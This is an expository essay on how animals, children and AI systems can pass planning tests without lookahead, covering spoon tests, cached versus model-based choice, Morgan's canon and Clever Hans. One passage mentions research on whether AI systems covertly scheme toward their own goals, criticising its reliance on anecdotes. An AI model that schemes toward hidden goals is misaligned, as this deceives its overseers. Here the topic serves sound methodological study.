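# Non-planning explanations of success on planning tests, in animals and AI systems

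## What planning tests measure

A planning test is a task researchers design so that success counts as evidence of lookahead, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible action sequences. Psychologists give these tests to young children and animals, and computer scientists give them to AI systems. A child or an ape usually has to pick up an object that it won't need until later. A language model typically gets a description of a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

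In all these cases the experimenter sees the behavior and has to infer the process behind it. That inference is uncertain because several processes other than lookahead can produce the right choice. A rich explanation of a success involves lookahead, while a lean explanation accounts for the same success without it.

### The spoon test

The spoon test, the best-known planning test for children and animals, comes from an Estonian children's tale that the psychologist Endel Tulving retold in 2005. A girl dreams of a birthday party where the guests get chocolate pudding, her favorite, but everyone has to bring a spoon and she has none. The next night she goes to bed holding one. Tulving took the spoon as a sign that the girl had imagined herself back at the party, and believed that only humans can do this. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf et al., 2014),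 he expected animal researchers to dispute the claim and offered the spoon test as a way to settle it.

The laboratory version of the spoon test usually takes place in two rooms. Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Moving beyond “Spoon” tasks*, divide it into four steps: the child encounters a problem without the means to solve it, spends some time elsewhere, learns that they will return to the first room, and then picks one item from a set to take back. In an experiment that Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues published in 2011, the problem was a locked box of stickers with a triangular or cross-shaped keyhole. Children first opened it with the matching key, which the experimenter then secretly swapped for a broken one. After 15 minutes of games in another room, each child chose one of four keys to take back. Scarf and colleagues report that 65% of the four-year-olds and 29% of the three-year-olds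 chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

So the four-year-olds were not guessing, but it is harder to say whether they imagined the return trip. A child who has seen a triangular key open a triangular hole may simply link the two and choose that key when it is among the options. Atance and colleagues point out that the girl in the story had to think of the spoon by herself, whereas the child in the laboratory sees the right answer laid out and is asked what to take. In one experiment they describe, only 14% of children aged three to five thought, without prompting, to pick up a bag of items they had earlier chosen for a coming problem, but 75% did when the experimenter asked what they should bring. In another, four-year-olds failed when the options included an item that had been useful before but would not be useful again, as one would expect if many children pass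 by remembering a link.

Experimenters have also run spoon tests with great apes and ravens, and the same doubt hangs over those results.

### Two ways of choosing

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward, has exact terms for the difference between looking ahead and relying on the stored results of past experience. The agent is in some state, s, such as a position in a maze, and can take an action, a. A policy is a rule, learned or given, that maps each state to an action. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action or state is, which the agent uses without predicting any consequences. The cached value of action a in state s, usually written Q(s, a), estimates all the reward that will follow, including reward several steps away.

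A model, in this vocabulary, is anything the agent can use to predict where an action leads and what reward comes with it. Model-based choice consults such a model. Model-free choice uses only cached values or a fixed policy. Written as rules, the two look like this:

Model-free: in state s, take the action a with the largest Q(s, a).

In state s, a model-based agent takes the action a with the largest Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)], where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. P is the probability that the action leads to s′, R is the immediate reward, and V is the expected future reward from s′.

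P(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′. R is the reward along the way, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. A full planner works out V(s′) by applying the same rule at each step from s′ to the end of the task. But an agent can easily combine planning with cached values by looking one step ahead and using a cached value for V(s′). For example, the "model-based" agent in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) predicts where its first choice will lead, then looks up stored values for what it will find there.

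The word "caching" in this sense comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They contrast caching with tree search, which chains together short-term predictions about each action in a sequence. Search takes time and memory, and errors build up. Using a cached value takes little computation, but the value is a single number that doesn't record which outcome made it high, so it doesn't change when that outcome loses its worth.

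### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Going left gives a reward of 2 now and nothing later. Going right gives no reward now but leads to a room with a reward of 6.

A greedy chooser compares only the immediate rewards, 2 on the left and 0 on the right, and goes left. A planner with a correct model adds up the rewards along each path, 2 for left and 6 for right, and goes right. So far this looks like a good test of lookahead.

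An agent with no model can learn the same choice from stored values, which all start at zero. After each step, it moves that step's stored value halfway toward the sum of the reward it received and the stored value of the place it reached. Its first trip to the right leaves Q(right) at 0, because the room has no stored value yet, but finding the 6 raises the room's value to 3. The second trip raises Q(right) to 1.5 and the room's value to 4.5. The third raises Q(right) to 3, which is more than the 2 for going left. If the agent explores enough to make those three trips, it will go right from then on, as the planner does.

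The two agents behave differently when the room's reward drops from 6 to 1. Suppose long training has brought Q(right) close to 6, and the experimenter now puts each agent directly into the room several times to discover the new reward. The planner recalculates, gets 1 for right and 2 for left, and goes left on its next visit to the junction. The other agent has a new stored value for the room, but Q(right) changes only when the agent goes right from the junction. It goes right three more times, as Q(right) falls to 3.5, then 2.25, then about 1.6, before it switches to left.

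| Chooser | First visit | After long training | Just after the 6 becomes a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Left | Left | Left |
| Planner with a correct model | Right | Right | Left |
| Stored values only | No preference | Right | Right |

Testing only after training gives just the middle column of choices, where the planner and the stored-value agent choose the same way. The last column alone is not enough either, because the greedy chooser also goes left there. The immediate switch from right to left distinguishes the planner from both.

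Greedy choosers are easy to distinguish from planners if the task is long enough for greedy choices to lead to failure. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats the step-by-step reasoning of language-model agents as a greedy policy. On two sets of questions that require following a chain of facts, accuracy fell quickly as the chain got longer when the agent scored one step at a time, and more slowly when it simulated some way ahead. This comparison distinguishes lookahead from greedy choice, but not from the use of good stored values.

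Subjects can also pass planning tests without planning or relying on stored values. A cue in the setup, such as a view of the apparatus, can prompt the right choice. A subject may pick an object because past rewards have made the object itself attractive. An animal may complete a sequence out of habit because it has performed it many times. The answer may have been in a language model's training data, or the model may have memorized a procedure that solves every problem of that type. Practice on a near copy of the test can produce a policy that already contains the right action for each situation.

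### How much a pass shows

Statisticians and philosophers have a standard way to express how far a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. The law of likelihood, which Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, applies to claims about animal minds, holds that evidence favors the hypothesis that made it more probable. For a planning test, the comparison is a ratio:

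likelihood ratio = P(pass | lookahead) ÷ P(pass | lean route)

Suppose a subject with lookahead would pass a test 90% of the time, and a subject that follows a cue would pass 80% of the time. A pass is then 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely with lookahead as with cue-following. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally probable should raise the probability of lookahead from 50% to about 53% after a pass, which is almost no change. A failure would be more informative. It is half as likely with lookahead (0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5), so it would lower the probability from 50% to about 33%.

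Repeated passes on the same test are rarely independent, so they add less evidence than independent passes would. Ten independent passes would multiply to a ratio of about 3.2, but a subject that spots the cue on the first trial will probably keep using it, so the later passes are nearly certain on either account. If each pass also earns a reward, the subject has ten chances to learn. Sober makes the related point that in causal models, data on how often one stimulus leads to one response cannot show how many hidden steps lie between them, but data on two different responses sometimes can. For planning, the second response might be what the subject does after the reward changes.

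A better design lowers the ratio's denominator, the probability that a subject passes without lookahead. If the experimenter removes the cue, so that a cue-follower can only guess among four items, the ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, and even odds become a 78% probability of lookahead. But that figure applies only when the alternative is cue-following. A subject that simply prefers the correct object might still pass 80% of the time, and the ratio against that explanation is still 1.125. The usual comparison with chance has the same limitation. When 65% of four-year-olds pick the right key out of four, the result is strong evidence against guessing but does little to rule out a learned link between key and keyhole.

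A test score can also understate the ability to plan. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave 30 adults a tube with a reward at the bottom and foil over the opening. They needed one tool to pierce the foil and another to hook the reward out. When the tube was in view, 67% picked exactly those two tools before trying anything, compared with 27% when it was in another room. Adults can plan, and all of the participants eventually got the reward. Martin-Ordas suggests that some of them avoided the mental effort of planning ahead. An ape or an AI system that fails a demanding test may likewise have an ability that it didn't use.

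All the probabilities in the cue example are invented, and in practice researchers rarely have good estimates of them. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking, who is associated with the law of likelihood, later noted that a given ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in every application. A ratio of 3.6 from a spoon test and the same ratio from a test of a language model may not be equally convincing. The ratio also doesn't account for how plausible each explanation was to begin with. To judge that, many psychologists have turned to Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one could explain the act.

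### Capable agents that do not look ahead

A non-planning explanation of an agent's success does not imply that the agent performed poorly. Psychologists widely use the two-step task to tell model-based from model-free choice in people. Each first choice leads to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to another state otherwise. A second choice then pays off with a probability that drifts slowly over the session. Kool and colleagues simulated agents on this task that ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. The model-based agents earned essentially no more reward, so total winnings on this task don't show whether an agent looks ahead.

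In the two-step task, the pattern of choices gives some information about whether an agent plans. After a reward that followed an unusual transition, a model-free agent tends to repeat its first choice, because that choice came before the reward. A model-based agent tends to switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state. Kool and colleagues built a version of the task in which, unlike in the original, looking ahead earns more reward, and their human participants looked ahead more in that version. Relying on stored values can even be more accurate than looking ahead. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, long training on a simple task favored stored values for actions far from the reward, because each extra step of search added error.

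*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations of AI agents focus on final task success and so offer little insight into how agents plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds evidence that overall accuracy combines distinct planning abilities, which larger models and longer reasoning do not improve uniformly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) applies a stricter test by checking plans against formal rules for what each action requires and changes, and by including tasks that have no solution. In its interactive tests, agents acted far more often than they inspected their surroundings, and most failed runs ended when an agent tried an action whose requirements were not met. Such checks are very good at catching bad plans, but they cannot establish how a system arrived at a good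 one.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes testing for planning by checking whether an agent revises its strategy in response to feedback within a session. The test counts an agent that repeats the same failed tool call as model-free, which seems reasonable. Revising a strategy is weaker evidence of planning, because a trained policy could easily include the rule "after this error, try something else", and an agent with that rule would revise its strategy without predicting anything.

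Researchers can also look for the planning process directly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets out causal criteria, based on a model's internal activity, for deciding whether the model is already preparing a later word while it produces the next one. Researchers lack this access in most planning tests, certainly those on apes, so they have to change the conditions and observe how behavior responds. A planner can adjust as soon as its model of the task includes the change, whereas an agent with cached values needs new experience first, and one that has memorized an answer will keep giving it. Failure to adjust does not rule out planning, because a planner that has not yet noticed the change will also make the wrong choice.

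## Morgan's canon and the preference for simpler explanations

Morgan, a British psychologist, published his canon in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, where he ranked mental faculties as higher or lower on a "psychological scale". *Morgan's Canon* (Steward, 2018) describes a scale with instinct at the bottom, reason at the top, and between them a broad category that Morgan called intelligence, which covered learning from experience. An ape that picks up a stick because sticks have brought it food would be showing intelligence in this sense, but it would be showing reason if it picked up the stick because it had worked out that it would need one tomorrow.

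By 1900 Morgan had added that the canon doesn't exclude explaining an action by a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has that process. This qualification covers most human behavior. When someone packs an umbrella, we can call it planning without first ruling out habit, because there is plenty of other evidence that people plan.

### Anecdotes and experiments

Morgan was responding to a science that relied heavily on stories. George Romanes had filled his book *Animal Intelligence* (1882) with reports of clever animals, many of them from amateurs. In one, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key. The witness wrote that the ape had recognized "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, Morgan complained in 1886 that this mixed an observed fact,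 that the ape untied the knots, with an inference about what it had recognized.

Morgan's remedy was to watch a behavior develop. His dog Tony learned by trial and error to open a gate by lifting its latch with his head. Morgan knew this because he had watched Tony from the beginning, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan also raised chicks in an incubator and found that they had to taste caterpillars to learn which ones to avoid.

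The contrast between Morgan and Romanes is easy to exaggerate. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, points out that Morgan praised Romanes's collection as valuable, and that Romanes often rejected the interpretations he printed. For example, one observer thought that ants held funerals. Romanes believed only that some ants bury their dead, and he attributed this to an instinct for hygiene, but later psychologists ridiculed him for the funeral claim.

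### How the canon became a preference for conditioning

As early as 1896, a reader equated the canon with the law of parsimony, the principle that one should not assume more causes than necessary. But Morgan had rejected the idea that the simplest explanation is the best one, writing that "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behavior was often one that credited the animal with humanlike thinking. Thomas reviewed 32 history of psychology textbooks published from 1991 to 2005, and 18 of them still presented the canon as a rule of parsimony.

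Morgan had ranked mental processes against one another, but many of the behaviorists who dominated the study of learning from the 1920s to the 1950s read him as ruling out mental explanations altogether. That left conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a stimulus or an action with what follows it, as the obvious explanation for almost anything an animal learned to do.

Conditioning kept its special position after behaviorism declined. Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, describes a standard method in which psychologists accept a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones. Thornton, Clayton and Grodziski, in *Animal minds*, observe that rigorous studies often use associative learning as the null hypothesis. Working scientists may be less attached to the contrast between association and cognition than the literature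 suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists found that most treat the canon as a parsimony principle but don't appear to think it separates association from cognition.

The word "killjoy" goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, discussed the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A romantic might suppose that the caller wants other monkeys to believe a leopard is near, while a killjoy would suppose that the sight of the leopard triggers the call. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, mentions a similar pair of labels, "boosters" and "scoffers". The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defended killjoy explanations in *Clever Animals and Killjoy Explanations in Comparative Psychology* (2010). Its abstract, reprinted in Improbable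 Research's *Psychology* (2010), begins with the awe that biologists feel when simple mechanisms produce something complex, such as an insect society. Shettleworth complained that people respond much less enthusiastically to the same kind of discovery about animal minds. "Killjoy" has since become a fairly neutral label for such explanations.

### Simpler in which respect?

The case for the canon depends on how strictly researchers apply it. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes a "conservative" version, under which researchers accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data, from a "restraining" version, under which they decline to accept the higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower one. Suppose a raven passes a spoon test and could have done so through a learned link between tool and food. Researchers applying the conservative version would conclude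 that it did, while those applying the restraining version would not yet draw a conclusion. Morgan argued for each version at different times.

The usual defense of the conservative version is that lower explanations are simpler. But an explanation can be simple in several respects, and Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, lists at least six. Here is how four kinds of simplicity might apply to an ape that passes a spoon test:

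| Kind of simplicity | Explanation it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less sophisticated mental processes | Learned link | The ape needs no idea of the future |
| Fewer assumptions about past experience | Lookahead, if the ape has rarely used such tools | A learned link requires a history of reward |
| Fewer separate evolutionary changes | Lookahead | Apes and humans could both have inherited it from one ancestor |
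| Ease of use | Lookahead | People explain one another's behavior this way |

A defender of the canon has to show that the first row should outweigh the rest, and nobody has done so. Counting the parts of each theory doesn't help much either. Heyes cites Sober's result that an explanation in which an animal has beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one in which it has beliefs alone.

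It is also uncertain how simple associative learning is. Fitzpatrick mentions the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who has long argued that traditional associative models can't explain even standard conditioning experiments. If Gallistel is right, researchers' default explanation has been a process they don't understand well. Fitzpatrick thinks this poor understanding is partly a result of treating associative learning as the default, since people rarely examine a hypothesis they accept without challenge.

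### Evolution and starting odds

Morgan's own defense of the canon was that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so an animal may have reached a stage where it has only the lower ones, and anyone who claims more should produce the evidence. Sober pointed out that, on Morgan's account of evolution, any faculty can increase or decrease as species diverge, so a species could just as well keep a higher faculty and lose a lower one. And if an animal has both, the order in which they evolved doesn't show which one produced a particular behavior.

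A better argument appeals to how common each process is. Heyes reports that researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, as well as in insects, molluscs and flatworms. It also contributes to complex human behavior, including judgments about cause and effect. If lookahead is much rarer, a lean explanation is more probable before anyone runs a test.

That argument is sound for some species, but the canon is supposed to cover all of them. For a chimpanzee, a fair starting probability of lookahead might be 50%, and a pass with the earlier likelihood ratio of 3.6 would raise it to 78%. If the starting probability for a fruit fly is 1%, the same pass should raise it only to about 3.5%. The starting figures can reasonably differ because a fruit fly has a tiny brain, while a chimpanzee has a large one and is closely related to humans, who certainly plan. A general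 preference for lower explanations leaves out this information.

So evolution supports the more modest practice of checking first whether associative learning explains a result, when researchers know that the species learns this way and the test gave it a chance to do so.

### Correcting for anthropomorphism

The most appealing defense of the canon is that people are too ready to see human minds in animals, and a rule that favors lower explanations will compensate. People do have this tendency, as Steward grants, citing the gods, ghosts and goblins they have invented to explain mindless events. But Steward and Fitzpatrick reply that adding a second bias is a poor way to correct the first. A researcher who always favors the lower explanation will make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other, and nothing guarantees that the two will balance.

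The canon might have prevented the discovery of the honeybee dance language. Karl von Frisch found that a returning bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food. Throughout his decades of work on the dance, a lower explanation was available, namely that the other bees simply followed the scent on the returning forager. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have missed the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start. One success can't show that bold hypotheses usually succeed, since failed ones tend to leave less of a record, but it is enough to make the conservative version of the canon look risky as a guide to research.

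Steward's other example is the ultrasonic cries that baby rats make when they are removed from the nest. Mark Blumberg and colleagues proposed that the cries are a by-product of a muscle contraction that helps return blood to the heart. They gave the rats clonidine, a drug that slows the heart, and found that it increased both the blood returning to the heart and the cries. They took this as strong support for their view and a warning against anthropomorphism. Steward agrees that the result made the physiological explanation more plausible than before, but argues that it didn't make that explanation more plausible than distress, because the experiment didn't test one against the other. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with planning tests by treating useful evidence that association could produce a success as proof that it did.

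### Suspending judgment

Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a principle he calls evidentialism. Under it, researchers should not endorse an explanation based on one cognitive process unless the evidence favors it over an explanation based on another, whichever process is higher. When the evidence favors neither, they should suspend judgment and look for evidence that would distinguish the two.

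This keeps what is valuable in the restraining version, since a researcher who claims lookahead still has to address the lean explanations, but it also requires a researcher who claims association to address lookahead. Halina makes a related demand in the debate over whether animals understand what others see and know. Halina argues that the confounds critics propose, meaning other factors that could have produced the experimental results, need independent empirical support and currently lack it.

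Steward argues that evidentialists can dismiss implausible explanations without the canon, because the evidence includes much more than the behavior in question. For example, worker ants carry the larvae to safety when an enemy attacks the nest, and someone could suggest that they do so out of love for the colony. But an animal capable of love should also show distress at a loss, seek contact and respond flexibly to different threats, and ants do little of this. Such background knowledge can make one explanation far more probable than another even if both fit a particular experiment.

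Evidentialism also doesn't require ruling out every alternative. Some critics of animal research have demanded results that no lower process could explain, and Fitzpatrick objects that no science meets that standard. The objection seems right for planning tests, because an inventive critic can always imagine a past experience that would have taught an animal the correct choice. It is more useful to ask how likely that experience was and what else it would have taught the animal.

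### Two opposite errors

Heyes calls it "simple-mindedness" to assume that an associative explanation is automatically better than a more cognitive one, and "association-blindness" to fail to consider association at all. Heyes finds association-blindness in many studies that report what animals "understand".

Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues on generosity in chimpanzees. Six females took turns choosing plastic tokens from a bucket. Tokens of one color brought a piece of banana to the chooser alone, and tokens of the other color brought a piece each to the chooser and a partner next door. The choosers picked the token that fed both animals significantly more often. When there was no partner, they chose at random. Horner and colleagues took the results as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

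Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee that hears paper rustle just before she eats may come to find the sound rewarding. The token that fed only her produced one burst of rustling and the token that fed both chimpanzees produced two, so she could come to prefer the second token without caring whether her partner ate. This explanation also fits the random choices in the control, where nobody unwrapped a second piece.

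Heyes argues that the experiment can't separate the two accounts, though she doesn't claim that the sound explains the choices. She says researchers need to specify rival explanations in enough detail to predict different results. Here, using a silent wrapper might distinguish them. A chooser who cares about her partner should still favor the token that feeds both, because she can see the other animal eating, whereas one who likes the sound should lose her preference.

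"The ape understands the problem" and "the ape learned an association" are too vague to test, because either can fit almost any result. Thornton and colleagues describe a study in which Chappell and Hawes tested more exact explanations. Orangutans had to get food out of a tube with four traps, and the experimenters varied which traps worked over 64 trials. Chappell and Hawes used a planning language from AI research to write out several procedures that an orangutan might be following, simulated each one on every trial, and compared the simulations with what the animals did. This comparison gives much more information than a count of successes, because two procedures with similar overall scores can fail on different trials. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, made a simpler explanation similarly exact, using a learning model that reproduced key patterns in planning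 studies of apes and ravens.

### What "lower" means for an AI system

Applying the canon to an AI system is harder, because one process can be lower than another in one sense and higher in a different sense. Steward borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One way to play tic-tac-toe is to memorize all 255,168 possible games, counting every order of moves, and play by rote. Another is to try each legal move, then each reply, and so on to the end of the game, which takes a few dozen lines of code. Rote recall sounds like the lower process, but it requires much more storage than the search program, which does more computation at each move.

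Steward suggests that a lower process is one that implies fewer further abilities, adapts less well to change and applies to a narrower range of problems. Memorization is lower in this sense, no matter how much storage it needs. This sense is also the most useful for a planning test because it leads to a prediction. If the aim changes so that three in a row loses, the search program needs only a new scoring rule, while the memorized games are of little use.

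The evolutionary arguments don't carry over well to language models. An ape's relatives provide evidence about its abilities, as does research on how apes learn. A language model has predecessors, but their abilities are often disputed for the same reasons. Explaining an ape's success by past reward usually requires assuming that the ape had some particular experience, and its keepers may know whether it did. A language model has trained on so much text that it has often quite likely met something close to the test problem. The need to assume past experience is therefore a much weaker objection to the lean explanation for a model than for an ape. The objection becomes stronger again if the problem is new and unlike anything in the training data.

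A simple training method does not imply a simple result either. Developers train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce error, much like the error correction in standard theories of conditioning. That describes how a network is produced but not how it solves a problem. Thornton and colleagues mention a parallel idea in animal psychology, Anthony Dickinson's theory that associative learning can produce rational, goal-directed action if it takes place within the right mental architecture. Morgan's qualification about independent evidence is more helpful here than the canon itself. Programmers write conventional chess programs to search ahead, and the code is independent evidence that the programs do so. For a trained network, that evidence has to come from examining its internal activity or from how it responds to changes in the problem.

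People have made both of the errors Heyes describes when judging AI. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare over-attribution to the case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following his owner's unconscious cues. Their AI example is image-recognition networks, some of which identified objects as accurately as people did but failed when images were changed in ways too small for a person to notice. The networks had been relying mostly on textures and patterns. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), draw a similar warning from the 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals of their own, has repeated some of the same mistakes, including a heavy reliance on anecdotes, for which Romanes was also criticized.

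Under-attribution often comes from a test that suits humans but not the subject. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object when an experimenter moved it inside a container, but the container turned out to be distracting them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models that got sums with large numbers wrong. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token while a longer number is split in an awkward place. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of another kind of under-attribution, mechanistic chauvinism, in which people dismiss a model's ability because it works differently from a human's. By this reasoning, a model could count as looking ahead even if it did so in a way no person does.

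## Cues that give away the next step

A subject can complete a long sequence correctly without knowing where it leads, as long as something present at each step indicates what to do next. A driver can reach an unfamiliar town this way by taking the turn each road sign indicates, but the method fails when a sign is missing. To find out whether an animal or an AI system is relying on such a cue, researchers have to identify the cue and remove it.

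### Clever Hans

Clever Hans answered arithmetic problems by tapping a front foot. To answer "eight" he had to tap eight times and stop. A horse could do this by working out the number before it started, or, without being able to add, by tapping until it saw a signal to stop.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse Hans could answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew it, so that tiredness or a bad mood would affect both kinds equally. Asked to tap out a number printed on a card, Hans was right on 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and on 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When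 they repeated the problems with the sums known, he got 29 of 31.

Pfungst lists five numbers that Hans tried to read without help. The horse tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4, 9 for 7, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. Every answer was too high, as one would expect if he was waiting for a signal to stop that never came.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly on 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and on 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Von Osten had at first insisted on smaller blinders, which Hans strained to see past, and in 39 of 108 trials the experimenters couldn't tell whether he had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those trials right, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. Von Osten counted both groups as trials without sight, which gives a combined score of about 53% and makes it look as if Hans could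 often answer without visual cues.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches found that the jerk usually came before the stop when Pfungst or another regular questioner was working with the horse. The timings for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were much less consistent. Controlling the movement gave better evidence. Questioners who suppressed it got wrong answers, and anyone who knew the signals could make Hans tap any number they liked.

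### Food that moves closer

Hans needed a person to provide his cue, but an animal pulling a string can produce the cue itself. In string-pulling tests, meat hangs from a perch on a long string, and a bird has to pull up some of the string with its beak, step on it to hold it, and repeat until it can reach the meat. Some crows and parrots do this within seconds of first encountering the problem, so some researchers have suggested that they work out the solution in their heads. But a bird could also tug at the string, see the meat come closer, and repeat what it just did. If seeing the food approach is rewarding, each pull encourages the next.

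In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) tested this second explanation by restricting what 12 wild crows could see. Four crows began with the ordinary problem, and three got the meat on their first trial. The experimenters then hung the string through a 3-centimeter hole in a sheet of plywood, so the crows could see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether it has moved closer. The share of pulls followed by a step fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and the crows made ten times as many errors. When a crow tried to pull and step without first looking down the hole, it made an error 63% of the time, compared with 9% when it had looked.

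The other eight crows had never pulled up food on a string before they were tested with the plywood. Four of them had no help. One of these solved the problem on its fifth trial and then improved gradually, while another pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it. The remaining four had a mirror that showed the meat from the side, and two of them solved the problem about as efficiently as the experienced crows.

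The mirror comparison is weak because it rests on two successes out of four against one out of four. The drop among the experienced crows is larger, but with only four birds the statistical test could not have produced a p-value below 0.0625, and Taylor and colleagues call for more work with bigger samples. A planner also might not have done much better. Taylor and colleagues reason that a crow with a mental picture of the task could imagine the effects of its pulls when it couldn't see them. But blocking the view can disrupt the execution of a plan, as when someone tries to thread a needle in the dark, as well as a habit of repeating what works.

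Experimenters can avoid this problem by looking at which string a bird chooses before its first pull, when it has had no feedback. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* predicts that when only one of two strings brings food, a bird that can simulate pulling should choose the right one without trial and error. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) describes an experiment of this kind, in which one string ran unbroken to a piece of meat and the other had a visible 10-centimeter gap. The crows showed no significant preference for the unbroken string.

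The crows in the 2010 experiment had similar trouble with crossed strings. After plenty of practice, they chose meat over a rock about 90% of the time when the two strings hung straight down or at a slant. When the strings crossed, the three groups chose correctly on 33% to 55% of trials. The lowest-scoring group significantly favored the string tied directly above the meat, even though that string was attached to the rock.

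The feedback explanation still has to explain why some birds fail. Goldfinches and siskins can also learn from reward, yet in earlier research only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved the ordinary problem within an hour. Taylor and colleagues suggest that birds with larger associative brain areas more quickly connect what they see with what they do. A decade later, Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, still described the role of associative learning in string-pulling as debated.

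### The trap tube

Sometimes an animal can tell the correct choice from the layout of the apparatus. In the trap-tube task, a piece of food lies inside a clear horizontal tube, to one side of a hole with a trap underneath. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. Choosing the right end seems to require predicting where the food will go.

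In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four capuchins 140 trials each. Three never did better than chance. The fourth reached 95% over the last 60 trials, but it did so by inserting the stick at the end farther from the food, a rule that ignores the trap. The rule always worked because the trap was in the middle of the tube, so the food lay between the trap and the nearer end. When the experimenters moved the trap off center, so that following the rule pushed the food into it, the monkey succeeded on only 20% of trials.

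Chimpanzees did better on this check. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two of five chimpanzees learned the standard task. In a second experiment, with the trap off center, one of the two failed only on its first attempt, and the other made three errors in 30 trials. The researchers concluded that the distance rule did not explain the chimpanzees' success. The two may have understood the trap, but they could also have used the distance rule on the standard tube and then quickly learned a new rule.

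Another control was to turn the tube upside down, so that the trap sat above the food and couldn't catch anything. An animal that understands the trap should then use either end, while one following a rule should keep avoiding the trap. The successful capuchin kept avoiding it. So did a chimpanzee named Megan, who inserted the stick at the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. Her experimenters concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

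Adult humans do the same thing. Ten college students pushed candy out of similar tubes and avoided the working traps whenever they could. When the traps were inverted, making them harmless, and the candy was nearer to one end, the students still inserted the stick at the far end on 36 of 40 trials. They were apparently pushing the candy the shortest distance, because they used both ends equally when it lay in the middle. Nineteen other students looked at drawings of a table with a reward they could rake in from either side. One side had a hole, but it was out of the reward's path. About four in five chose the side with no hole, and most said the reward was less likely to get lost there.

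The inverted tube is therefore a poor way to show that an animal lacks understanding. If people who understand the trap choose the far end 90% of the time, and a subject that follows the distance rule always does, then the rule-follower is only about 1.1 times as likely as those people to make that choice. It is also hard to interpret the behavior of an animal that stops avoiding the trap when the tube is inverted. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, point out that inverting the tube changes its appearance as well as its function, so the animal may just be treating it as a new problem.

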